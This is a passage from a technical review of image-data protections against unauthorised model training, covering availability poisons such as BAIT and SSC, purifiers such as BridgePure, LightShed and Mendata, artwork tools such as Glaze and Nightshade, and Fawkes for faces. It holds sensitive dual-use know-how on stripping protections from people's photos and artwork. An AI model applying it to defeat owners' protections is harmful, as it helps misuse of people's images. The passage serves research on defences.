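BridgePure learns the reverse step with a *diffusion bridge*, a variant of the diffusion models that generate images. An ordinary diffusion model learns from pictures to which random noise has been added in small steps until nothing else is left. A network learns to undo each step, and can then make a new picture by starting from fresh noise. A bridge has a second picture at the far end instead of noise. In the simplest kind, the picture at time $t$, between 0 and 1, is

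$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,x'+s\sqrt{t(1-t)}\,z .$$

Here $x$ is the clean picture, $x'$ is its protected version, $z$ is random noise and $s$ sets the amount of noise. The formula gives the clean picture at $t=0$, the protected one at $t=1$, and a noisy blend in between. If a pixel has the value 100 in the clean picture and 108 in the protected one, the halfway value is 104 plus some noise. The network receives the blend, the time and the protected picture, and learns which direction leads back to 100. BridgePure uses a different noise schedule, but its bridge has the same two fixed ends. To clean a new picture, the exploiter starts from the protected version and follows the network's directions back in 40 steps.

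DiffPure, an earlier purifier, adds noise to the protected picture, then uses an ordinary diffusion model to remove the noise. The added noise masks the perturbation, but also fine detail. On photographs of cars, DiffPure blurred the lights, tyres and wheel hubs, while BridgePure kept them sharp. Wang, Lu and colleagues also measured how closely purified CIFAR-10 images resembled the originals. BridgePure's images were closer to the originals than the protected images were, while the other purifiers' images were further away.

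### Accuracy by number of pairs

For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang, Lu and colleagues split the 50,000 training images into 40,000 for the exploiter to clean and 10,000 from which they drew the pairs. After purification, they trained a ResNet-18 on the 40,000 images and tested it on clean ones. The tables give its accuracy, averaged over five runs. They include two methods not yet mentioned. Deep Confuse trains a network to generate the perturbations, and One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel in each image.

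On CIFAR-10, the model reached 94.0% without protection.

| Protection | Not purified | 500 pairs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 23.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 21.0 | 84.3 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Targeted adversarial poisons | 9.5 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| Random clusters | 13.9 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
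| Autoregressive perturbations | 13.5 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| NTGA | 12.9 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| GUE | 12.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Deep Confuse | 15.1 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 13.7 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

On CIFAR-100, it reached 74.3% without protection.

| Protection | Not purified | 500 pairs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
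| Error-minimising noise | 6.7 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 7.1 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| Targeted adversarial poisons | 3.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Random clusters | 2.6 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 2.0 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| NTGA | 1.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| GUE | 19.5 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
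| Deep Confuse | 36.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 12.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.2 |

With 500 pairs, the exploiter undoes seven of the nine protections on CIFAR-10 almost completely. The other two, robust error-minimising noise and targeted adversarial poisons, take more pairs to remove. Neither relies only on a simple pattern tied to the label, so the bridge probably has more to learn. With 4,000 pairs, even these two lower the exploiter's accuracy by only about one point or less on CIFAR-10, and by one to three points on CIFAR-100.

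The figures are slightly optimistic, because Wang, Lu and colleagues ran BridgePure with four combinations of settings and report the best. An exploiter could make much the same choice by testing each combination on some of its own clean images.

Comparing BridgePure with D-VAE, a purifier that needs no clean data, gives a fair idea of how much the pairs add. On CIFAR-10, D-VAE restored accuracy to between 83% and 90%, three to ten points less than BridgePure with 4,000 pairs. On CIFAR-100, the difference was between about 10 and 18 points.

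### The same clean images used in two ways

An exploiter with 500 clean images could also add them to the protected ones and train on the mixture. Wang, Lu and colleagues compared the two uses. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the nine protections.

| Use of the clean images | CIFAR-10, 500 images | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-100, 500 | CIFAR-100, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the training set | 49.3 | 80.3 | 24.0 | 49.6 |
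| Run through the tool to make pairs | 91.9 | 93.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The first row fits the earlier experiments on mixtures, in which the exploiter's accuracy depended mostly on how many clean images it had. Adding 4,000 clean images to 40,000 protected ones gives a protection ratio of about 91%, and an accuracy of 80.3% is typical at that ratio.

The second row is an exception because a clean image in a pair helps to recover the content of 40,000 other images, whereas a clean image in the training set teaches the model only what that image shows. The exploiter can therefore do better than the clean-only baseline. For an owner who wants protected images to contribute nothing, this is a much worse failure than dilution, because after purification the images contribute almost as much as they would unprotected.

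The exploiter may not need even 500 pairs. Against random clusters, 100 pairs brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 93%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, 100 pairs is about one per class, and accuracy reached only 50%. With 200 pairs it reached 69%.

An exploiter may care about only a few classes, such as particular people. When Wang, Lu and colleagues took pairs from only 10 or 20 of the classes in CIFAR-100, five pairs per class raised accuracy on those classes above what it had been without any protection. This is probably because the other classes were still protected. A model trained on protected classes seldom predicts them for clean images, as happened with the protected birds, so it was less likely to mistake an image from a cleaned class for one of the others.

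The results also hold for larger pictures and for faces. On a dataset of 100 people, the face recogniser reached 87.8% accuracy without protection and 1.7% with error-minimising noise. When the exploiter had 500 pairs, or about five per person, accuracy returned to 87.8%. Targeted adversarial poisons again protected the data better, but accuracy still reached 82.5% with 500 pairs and 87.5% with 4,000.

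The computing required would not deter a company. Training the bridge took about a day on one high-end graphics processor. Cleaning 64 larger pictures took 138 seconds, so cleaning a million would take about 25 days on one such processor.

### How closely the pairs must match

For photographs, the exploiter needs pairs made with the same protection and from similar images. Bridges trained on one protection generally did little against another. Bridges trained on CIFAR-100 pairs restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to over 90% when the protection was One-Pixel Shortcut or random clusters, but accuracy stayed between 28% and 78% with the other seven protections. When bridges trained on CIFAR-10 pairs were applied to CIFAR-100, accuracy did not exceed 59% with any protection.

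In the main experiments, Wang, Lu and colleagues generated the perturbations for the 40,000 images and the 10,000 together, which they acknowledge gives the exploiter a slightly stronger leak than their scenario allows. They did this because methods such as error-minimising noise optimise the perturbations for a particular set of images, so running the method separately on a few new pictures may produce a different kind of noise.

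A repeat of the test used three protections built from the 40,000 images alone and then applied to the new ones. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 93% for all three. This answers the objection for class-wise error-minimising noise, One-Pixel Shortcut and targeted adversarial poisons, but not for noise that the owner optimises separately for every image. An owner who generates such noise privately and never shares the method is harder to attack in this way.

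A platform that perturbs every upload can't keep its protection tool private, because anyone can open an account, upload a clean picture and download the protected copy. The same would apply to a platform that used parameter matching. Wang, Lu and colleagues did not test BridgePure against that method, whose perturbations are about three times as large as the usual ones. In their closest test, on photographs of cars and pets with a perturbation budget of 16/255, BridgePure needed at most 1,000 pairs of clean and protected pictures to restore accuracy to its original level.

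### Protected artwork

Artists mostly want to stop image generators from copying their style. An imitator needs only a few paintings to imitate one, because they can *fine-tune* an existing generator, which means training it further on those paintings. Glaze makes a painting's features resemble those of another style. Mist interferes with the steps a generator uses to turn noise into a picture. Nightshade targets whole concepts, so that a picture of a dog teaches the generator something closer to a cat, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains.

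Wang, Lu and colleagues tested BridgePure on 20 paintings by one digital artist, who had given permission. They protected the paintings with Glaze or Mist, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on the protected versions. The generator's pictures were covered in irregular patterns after Glaze and in blocks after Mist. The exploiter then took five or ten other paintings by the same artist, ran them through the same tool, and cut the originals and protected versions into overlapping pieces to make 1,000 pairs. When the protected paintings were purified with a bridge trained on these pairs, the generator's imitations no longer showed the patterns.

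Five paintings is a very small leak, and most working artists have shown far more than that without protection. But the evidence is weaker than for classifiers. It consists of example pictures for one artist, with no viewer ratings and no measure of how closely the imitations matched the artist's style. In these pictures, BridgePure left fewer visible traces than three other purifiers and preserved brushstrokes that the best of them smoothed away.

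Pairs also carried over much more easily between artworks than between photographs. A bridge trained on Monet's paintings cleaned the digital artist's work, and one trained on pairs from Mist cleaned paintings protected with Glaze.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) also uses public protection tools, and it both detects and removes the protection. The exploiter runs unprotected images through the tools and trains a network on the results. Given a picture, the network outputs an estimate of the perturbation alone. LightShed then measures the entropy of that estimate, which is low if the estimate is nearly blank and higher if it contains a varied pattern. If the entropy exceeds a set threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate from it.

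This works because the perturbations are too regular. Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade add structured patterns that follow the shapes in the picture, rather than evenly spread noise. They also found that layering one protection over the other made the structure easier to detect, so an artist who uses both programs may be more exposed than one who uses only one of them.

LightShed detected 99.98% of images protected by Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the unprotected ones. It had been trained on this protection, so a new or private method could do better against it, although Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained network can recognise several protections.

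LightShed appears to be weaker at removal. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary image-editing models, which they gave pictures protected by Mist and a short instruction such as "Denoise this image". The editing models did significantly better than LightShed in a user study of picture quality and faithfulness to the style. This paper and the LightShed paper share an author, so the comparison is less likely to be biased against LightShed.

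An exploiter who uses an editing model needs no pairs, protection tool or clean images. The model's knowledge of clean images comes from the enormous collections its developer trained it on, much as a pretrained classifier's knowledge comes from someone else's clean images. Pleimling and colleagues removed six different protections this way, and larger and newer models generally worked better. They also tried to build perturbations for two of the protections that would survive their own editing model, but failed both times.

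These models clean a picture by adding noise and then rebuilding it, but a setting strong enough to destroy the perturbation can also change what the picture shows, such as the identity of a face. The six protections were watermarks and defences against image generators, so the results don't show how well a classifier would learn from images cleaned this way.

### Keeping exploiters away from the tools

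Wang, Lu and colleagues know of no protection that withstands purification by diffusion models. Their proposals therefore try to stop exploiters from making pairs:

- Open-source protections could use secret settings or random seeds, so that outsiders cannot reproduce the exact perturbations.
- Developers could stop offering programs that run on a user's own computer, as Glaze does, because nobody can control what goes through them.
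- Online services could check identity and ownership. For artists, a service would keep a register in which each style belongs to one user, and would refuse to protect works in any other style.

The ownership check should make it harder to build pairs from stolen photographs, but the results with Monet's paintings suggest that it would help little with artwork. An exploiter could register its own style, have a few works protected and use the resulting pairs to clean somebody else's paintings.

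Secret settings look more promising for photographs, since bridges trained on one protection worked poorly on another. But a service would have to vary the settings without weakening the protection, and one experiment shows that variation can weaken it. When Wang, Lu and colleagues protected each CIFAR-10 image with one of five methods chosen at random, the exploiter reached 61.6% accuracy without purifying the images. Purifying them using 500 pairs from the same mixture raised accuracy to 93.1%.

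A developer cannot recall a protection program once people have downloaded it. The developer can release a better version, but exploiters can keep the old one and use it on every picture it protected.

### Purifying with a clean reference set

An exploiter without access to the owner's tool can't make matched pairs of clean and protected images, but it can still compare the two as groups. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) describes a purifier that works this way. The exploiter needs a small reference set in which most of the images are clean, and a pretrained network that turns images into features. It doesn't need to know how the protected images were altered. It can gather the reference set itself or use an automatic detector to pick out images that look clean.

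Mendata makes small changes to the untrusted images until their features, as a group, are distributed like those of the reference images. If $x_i$ is an untrusted image, $r_i$ is the change the exploiter makes to it, $z_j$ is a reference image and $h$ is the feature network, the problem has the form

$$\min_{r}\Big[\,W\big(\{h(x_i+r_i)\},\{h(z_j)\}\big)+\lambda\sum_i\|r_i\|\,\Big].$$

The second term keeps the changes small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the untrusted features must move to match the distribution of the reference features. If the untrusted features lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the reference features at 2 and 3, moving each untrusted feature two units makes them match, so the distance is 2.

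The distance is hard to compute for thousands of images, so Mendata estimates it with a second network. This network scores each set of features, and the score may not change faster than the features do. The largest gap it can produce between the two groups' average scores equals the Wasserstein distance. In the small example, a score equal to the position on the line gives averages of 0.5 and 2.5, so the gap is again 2. Mendata alternates between training the scoring network to widen the gap and changing the images to close it.

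Huang, Gong and Reiter report that Mendata works well against poisoning that makes a model misclassify one chosen image, or any image with a hidden trigger. It also defeated *data tracing*, in which an owner marks images to show later that a model was trained on them. The models kept high accuracy even when the reference set contained a small fraction of manipulated images.

Their tests do not cover availability attacks, and the approach may not work well against them. With targeted adversarial poisons, the protected images as a whole may contain about the same mix of features as clean ones, but under the wrong labels, so a comparison that ignores labels would reveal little to correct. The exploiter could compare one class at a time, but would then need clean reference images for every class.

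Mendata also makes the features of the untrusted images more like those of the exploiter's clean data. This may remove some of what made the images worth taking, because an exploiter usually wants protected images that show something its clean data lacks, such as new people or unusual breeds of dog. BridgePure has less of this problem because it starts from each protected picture and learns only to undo the protection tool's changes.

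### Detection by source

Detecting protected data can be much easier than cleaning it. In a simple test described by Yu and Sakuma, an exploiter who has collected images from several websites trains a separate model on each site's images and tests all the models on clean images. Models trained on clean sites do well, but a model trained only on protected images does very badly. In their experiments, the test identified the source protected by parameter matching every time.

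An exploiter can expose the protection by training on each source separately, because mixing the sources hides it. Suppose that 80% of the exploiter's training set comes from one protected site and the rest is clean. A model trained on the whole set reaches about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which could have many causes. A model trained only on the protected site's images reaches 19.4%, because every one of them is protected. A model trained only on the clean images would reach at least 69%, judging by other experiments with slightly fewer images.

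The exploiter needs very few clean images for this, because they are used only to test the models, not to train one. With 100 labelled test images, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about four points if the true accuracy is 20% and about five points if it is 70%. A gap of 50 points is far larger than either error.

The test takes extra computing time, as Yu and Sakuma point out. But each image is used to train only two models, the one for its own site and the final one. If the exploiter trains every model for the same number of passes, the test roughly doubles the computing time for training, however many sites there are.

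However, the 100% detection rate comes from favourable conditions. All the sources in these experiments held the same kind of images, so only protection could make one much worse than the rest. Real websites hold different kinds of images. A model trained on a site full of drawings would also do badly on photographs, and the exploiter might reject the site by mistake. The test also needs enough images from each source to train a model, so one person's account can't be treated as a source.

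Detection becomes less reliable when a site contains both protected and clean images. If only 40% of a site's users protect their images with parameter matching, a model trained on that site might reach about 72% accuracy, and the exploiter could attribute the shortfall to poor images or bad labels. With the older protections, accuracy would hardly fall, so the exploiter wouldn't detect them but would also have little reason to care.

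### Is discarded data a success for the owner?

Yu and Sakuma accept that detection by source defeats parameter matching as an attack on the exploiter's model. But they argue that an exploiter who identifies protected data will discard it, which at least hampers its unwanted use.

The reply is sound for owners who only want their pictures kept out of training, because they get what they wanted whether the images damage the model or lead the exploiter to leave them out. People who never protected their pictures may also benefit, because an exploiter who rejects a whole site gives up the clean pictures on it too.

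The reply does not help an owner who wants to damage the model, because the exploiter's model returns to the clean-only baseline once the protected images are discarded. In the example above, that baseline is higher than the accuracy from training on the mixture, so the exploiter gains by discarding the images.

The reply also assumes that the exploiter can do nothing better than discard the data. An exploiter that can purify the images can instead use detection to find the ones that need cleaning. If it finds a protected site and can upload pictures to it, it knows that the site's images are protected and can make matched pairs of clean and protected copies. The reply therefore depends on whether BridgePure, given such pairs, would succeed against parameter matching, which is the most important untested question here.

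An exploiter without a working purifier can keep the files and try again later. Pleimling and colleagues stress that an owner has only one chance to protect an image, while methods for removing protection keep improving. Excluding the files from training protects the owner permanently only if the exploiter also deletes its copies and cannot download them again.

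## Does a pretrained model give the exploiter the same advantage?

An exploiter without suitable clean images can often download a network already trained on them. Standard image networks are free to download with parameters learned from ImageNet, and companies commonly fine-tune one because this takes less data and computing than training from scratch.

A pretrained network retains what it learned from clean data, which makes it less likely to rely on the perturbation as a shortcut. A network with random parameters has no features for ears or wings, so it learns the perturbation more easily than the content of the picture. A pretrained network has these features and only has to connect the relevant ones to the label "dog", which the protected images still carry.

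An exploiter with extra clean data gains almost nothing from the protected pictures. But a pretrained network can let the exploiter learn from them, much as purification does, even when the owner has protected a whole class.

### Training only the last layer

In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts*, the first version of their paper, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed pretrained networks as a countermeasure. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear layer on the features it produced. They report that this defeated the protections of the time, and they expect it to work when the pretraining images resemble the protected ones.

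Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested error-minimising noise against two networks pretrained on images without labels. They applied the noise to every CIFAR-10 training image. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Network at the start | Layers trained | Trained on clean images | Trained on protected images |
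|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random parameters | All | 94.77 | 19.93 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | All | 95.22 | 68.79 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Last only | 89.71 | 82.16 |
| ResNet-50, random parameters | All | 94.42 | 18.89 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | All | 95.09 | 66.05 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | Last only | 93.03 | 85.15 |

An exploiter who freezes the ImageNet network loses two points on clean data but gains 19 points on protected data. When every layer can change, training can still adapt the features to the noise.

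The rows for CIFAR-10 pretraining describe an unlikely exploiter, because that network had already been trained on clean copies of the protected images. The ImageNet rows are more realistic, but the last one favours the owner in one respect, because Lu and colleagues made its noise against the same frozen network that the exploiter used.

### How much accuracy returns with other protections

*When Priors Backfire* presents the weakness as new, although these two earlier papers had found it. Its contribution is a much broader test, covering six existing protections, four convolutional networks and three datasets. The exploiter starts from ImageNet parameters and trains every layer on fully protected data. One of the protections, 14A, creates its perturbations using CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The last row shows BAIT, the paper's own method.

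| Protection on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 from scratch | ResNet-18 pretrained | ResNet-50 from scratch | ResNet-50 pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 84.10 | not given | 86.48 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 | 13.45 | 57.54 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18 | 74.46 | 25.57 | 85.06 |
| Random clusters | 13.54 | 54.20 | 15.94 | 65.00 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 12.23 | 85.68 |
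| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 12.97 | 71.42 |
| 14A | 41.34 | 65.70 | 24.85 | 72.81 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 10.01 | 14.82 |

Of the six older methods, TUE gave the strongest protection against networks trained from scratch, but it gave almost none against a pretrained network. GUE worked well against ResNet-18 but failed against ResNet-50, so an owner who had tested only the smaller network would have greatly overestimated its protection.

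To check that the pretraining was responsible, the researchers replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time. The exploiter's accuracy fell steadily as they did so.

These figures may understate the problem, because fine-tuning on clean images reached only 84% to 88% accuracy in this set-up, whereas ordinary training from scratch reaches about 94%. Lu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 by 224 pixels for their ImageNet network and reached 95.09%. A more careful exploiter would probably recover more accuracy from protected data too.

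The content of the pretraining images seems to matter, as Yu and colleagues expected. On protected CIFAR-10, networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 scored about 12 to 33 points higher than networks pretrained on photographs of house numbers, for all five older protections compared. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with protection, because house numbers are poor preparation for recognising animals. The order reversed on CIFAR-100 with error-minimising noise, where the network pretrained on house numbers reached 62.57%, against 33.67% for one pretrained on CIFAR-10. An owner with unusual pictures therefore can't assume that ordinary pretrained networks will be useless on them.

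### BAIT: making the perturbation overpower the picture

*When Priors Backfire* tests whether the older methods failed only because their surrogates were untrained networks, by giving three of the methods a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.46% to 56.08% for robust error-minimising noise, but only from 61.82% to 59.84% for error-minimising noise, and hardly at all for TUE.

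This is probably because these methods search for noise that makes the correct label easier to predict. If the surrogate can already recognise dogs, the noise can do this by making a picture of a dog look more like a dog, which doesn't harm the exploiter.

BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) removes that option. It uses one shared perturbation per class and solves the following problem:

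$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big],\qquad i\neq j .$$

Here $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, $\delta^i$ is that class's perturbation and $y^i$ is its label. The right-hand part simulates the exploiter, who trains on dog images with the dog perturbation and the label "dog". The left-hand part adds the cat perturbation to the same dog images and adjusts it until the network outputs "cat". All the pretrained features in these images indicate "dog", so the cat perturbation has to outweigh them.

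The procedure repeats five steps:

1. A generator network proposes a perturbation for each image. The owner averages these within each class and keeps the result within 8/255.
2. The owner copies the pretrained surrogate and trains the copy for one step on images that carry their own class's perturbation.
3. The owner picks a wrong class for each image, adds that class's perturbation and measures how far the copy is from predicting the wrong label.
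4. The owner adjusts the generator to reduce this error.
5. The original surrogate takes a training step on images with the updated perturbations of their own classes.

The wrong pairings exist only in this simulation. The owner publishes dog images with the dog perturbation and the correct label. The exploiter's network then learns the shortcut, because the perturbation is now a stronger signal than the animal's appearance.

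The wrong class is chosen in three stages of increasing difficulty, each lasting 30 passes through CIFAR-10. It is first the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then a random class, and finally the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. The exploiter reached 23.68% accuracy with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two and 14.40% with all three, though dropping a stage may also have shortened the optimisation.

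The owner does not need to know the exploiter's starting parameters. Perturbations made with a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet held accuracy to between 9.75% and 22.89% when the exploiter's network was pretrained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers. An untrained surrogate also worked, holding accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 22.83%, compared with 20.77% for a pretrained one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the wrong pairings, not the surrogate.

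### Where BAIT falls short

On CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1% accuracy, pretrained networks still reached 20.77% to 28.02% on data protected by BAIT. That is about 37% to 46% of their accuracy on clean data.

Strong JPEG compression removes most of the protection. Accuracy was 27.48% at a quality of 20 out of 100 but rose to 68.08% at 10, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. *When Priors Backfire* discounts this result because such compression visibly damages the pictures. That is a weak defence, since an exploiter who wants a working classifier doesn't need the training images to look good.

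BAIT also did poorly when the task changed from naming an object to tracing its outline. The score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one. For aeroplanes, BAIT lowered the score from 80.9% to 40.0%, while UnSeg, which was designed for this task, lowered it to 30.5%. For bicycles, the score with BAIT rose from 35.6% to 49.0%, so the network did better with the protected images than with clean ones.

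Sharing perturbations also makes BAIT vulnerable to protection leakage, which the paper does not test. For CIFAR-10, one matched pair from each of the ten classes would reveal nearly all the perturbations, whereas BridgePure generally needed hundreds of pairs.

### Why frozen early layers weaken protection

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni et al., 2026) examines which pretrained layers help the exploiter most. A ResNet-18 passes each image through an initial layer and then four blocks. The early blocks detect simple patterns, and the later ones combine them into objects. In these experiments, the exploiter loaded pretrained parameters, froze two of the blocks and trained the rest of the network on protected CIFAR-10. SHR is a protection that combines synthetic noise with optimisation for robustness.

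| Protection | From scratch | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |
| SHR | 12.06 | 13.96 | 43.19 |

Freezing the early blocks weakened the protection far more than freezing the late ones. The comparison did not include a pretrained network with every layer trainable, so it cannot separate the effect of loading the pretrained parameters from the effect of freezing them. *When Priors Backfire* partly fills this gap by comparing freezing a block with training every layer. Under several older protections, freezing an early block raised the exploiter's accuracy, and freezing a late block lowered it.

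Wang, Ni and colleagues explain the result as *semantic filtering*. They measured the relative change a perturbation causes in each layer's output. In a network trained from scratch on protected images, this change grew from layer to layer because the network had learned to amplify the perturbation. Frozen pretrained layers can't learn to do this. Their outputs for a protected image and its clean original were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the early blocks, so little of the perturbation reached the later layers.

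They attribute the filtering to frequency, because they believe pretrained early layers respond less to fine detail, where the perturbations are relatively strong. To test this, they pretrained networks with small extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which forces those layers to pick out features that help identify objects. As they gave the extra classifiers more weight, accuracy under error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. This supports the idea that early layers filter the perturbations, but does not show that frequency is the cause.

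An owner could make perturbations directly against the pretrained parameters. When the exploiter used the same parameters, the best version of this approach held accuracy to between 10.28% and 28.19%, depending on which layers the exploiter trained. Accuracy rose to 45% or more when the exploiter used other pretrained parameters in the same kind of network, so the owner would have to guess which parameters the exploiter had chosen.

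### Perturbations that pass through the early layers

Their own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), tries to avoid that guess. It resembles error-minimising noise, with an added condition on the surrogate's early layers:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big\|G_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-G_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\|^2\Big].$$

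$G$ is a *Gram matrix*, a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places. A channel is the map of one filter's responses across the image. If one channel responds with 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another with 2, 1 and 0, their entry is $1\times2+0\times1+2\times0=2$. $G_\theta$ comes from the surrogate's early layers, and $G_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen reference network applied to the clean image.

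For each batch of images, the owner trains the surrogate for a few steps under this condition, then moves each perturbation a small step in the direction that lowers the surrogate's classification loss. The owner then clips each perturbation to 8/255 and returns the surrogate to its earlier state.

Wang, Ni and colleagues describe this as aligning the perturbation with the content of natural images. However, the extra term in the formula trains the surrogate and does not act on the perturbation directly. SSC therefore seems to work by making the surrogate imitate an exploiter whose early layers behave like pretrained ones, which pushes the perturbation towards patterns that such layers let through.

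In the main tests, the exploiter froze the initial layer and the first block of a ResNet-18. In the "strengthened" columns, the model was pretrained with the extra classifiers, on CIFAR-100 for the first row and CIFAR-10 for the others.

| Protected dataset | SSC, from scratch | SSC, ImageNet parameters | Best older method, ImageNet parameters | SSC, strengthened | Best older method, strengthened |
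|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.34 | 32.96 | 46.88 | 47.17 | 56.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.58 | 24.39 | 40.66 | 49.05 | 60.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.92 | 31.56 | 49.35 | 34.69 | 47.03 |

SSC beat seven older methods in every pretrained test, usually by a wide margin, but it hinders the exploiter without fully stopping it. On CIFAR-10, the exploiter still reached 42.17% accuracy with a pretrained VGG-11, and 55.29% when the extra classifiers were weighted most heavily.

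BAIT's 14.40% on CIFAR-10 does not show that it protects better than SSC, because BAIT was tested on a network in which every layer could change and SSC on one with frozen early layers. Neither paper tests the other's method. *When Priors Backfire* reports that BAIT stayed fairly effective when the exploiter froze an early block. A direct comparison would also need to test both methods on a network with every layer frozen except the last, the setup that restored the most accuracy in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

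### A pretrained model and extra clean data together

A real exploiter is likely to have both a pretrained network and some clean images. Wang, Ni and colleagues did not test SSC in that case. *When Priors Backfire* tested BAIT in the mixtures described earlier. When 90% of the images were protected, the exploiter did slightly better by training on the whole mixture than on the clean images alone. BAIT can keep a pretrained network from learning much from protected images, but the network can still learn from clean ones.

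That test probably also overstates the owner's protection, because it used the same weak fine-tuning set-up. An exploiter who freezes a network with good features has to train only a linear layer, and a small number of clean labelled images may be enough for that. Nobody has tested BAIT or SSC against an exploiter who trains such a layer on a mixture of clean and protected images.

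## What happens when a person's photos or an artist's works are already online?

The unauthorised trainer's clean data may include older pictures that the owner posted without protection, and poisoning new pictures does not remove those copies. Friends, employers and newspapers may have posted other unprotected pictures.

Clean pictures of the owner that are already online harm the owner more than clean pictures of strangers do, because they connect the owner's face with their name. The protection ratio that matters is the one within a single person's photographs or a single artist's works, just as it was within the bird class in CIFAR-10. That ratio can be low even if the owner never posts another clean picture.

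### Leaked photographs and decoy accounts

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a free program that alters photographs of faces before their owner posts them. It relies on the way face recognisers work, which is to turn each photograph into an embedding and compare embeddings. Fawkes moves the embedding of the user's photograph towards that of a very different person:

$$\min_\delta\ \text{dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\,\Phi(x_T)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|\le\rho .$$

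Here $x$ is the user's photograph, $x_T$ is a photograph of the other person, $\Phi$ is the network that produces the embeddings, and $\rho$ limits how visible the change is. A recogniser trained on the altered photographs links the user's name to the wrong embeddings. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of the user, the picture's embedding lies closer to somebody else's.

Perturbing photographs worked very well in 2020 when every training photograph was protected. Shan and colleagues gave 50 protected photographs of one team member to face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. With the stronger perturbations, none of the three services recognised that person in any of 32 unprotected photographs.

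A few clean photographs undid much of the protection. Shan and colleagues trained a recogniser on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured how often it failed to identify the protected person in new photographs. The failure rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of that person's training photographs were clean.

Posting many more protected photographs does not reliably stop a recogniser from identifying someone who uses Fawkes alone. A person with 100 clean photographs online would have to post about 570 protected ones to bring the clean share down to 15%. In Shan's experiment, the recogniser still identified people about 61% of the time at that share. This result does not support his claim, in UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, that Fawkes keeps working when protected photographs outnumber clean ones.

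The claim fits better with a second remedy, a decoy account. The user opens an account under another name and fills it with pictures of a friend or a computer-generated face. Fawkes alters these pictures so that their embeddings resemble those of the user's own clean photographs. In the formula, $x$ is now the decoy picture and $x_T$ is the user's clean photograph. The recogniser's training data then has similar embeddings under two names, so it often labels a new photograph of the user with the decoy's name.

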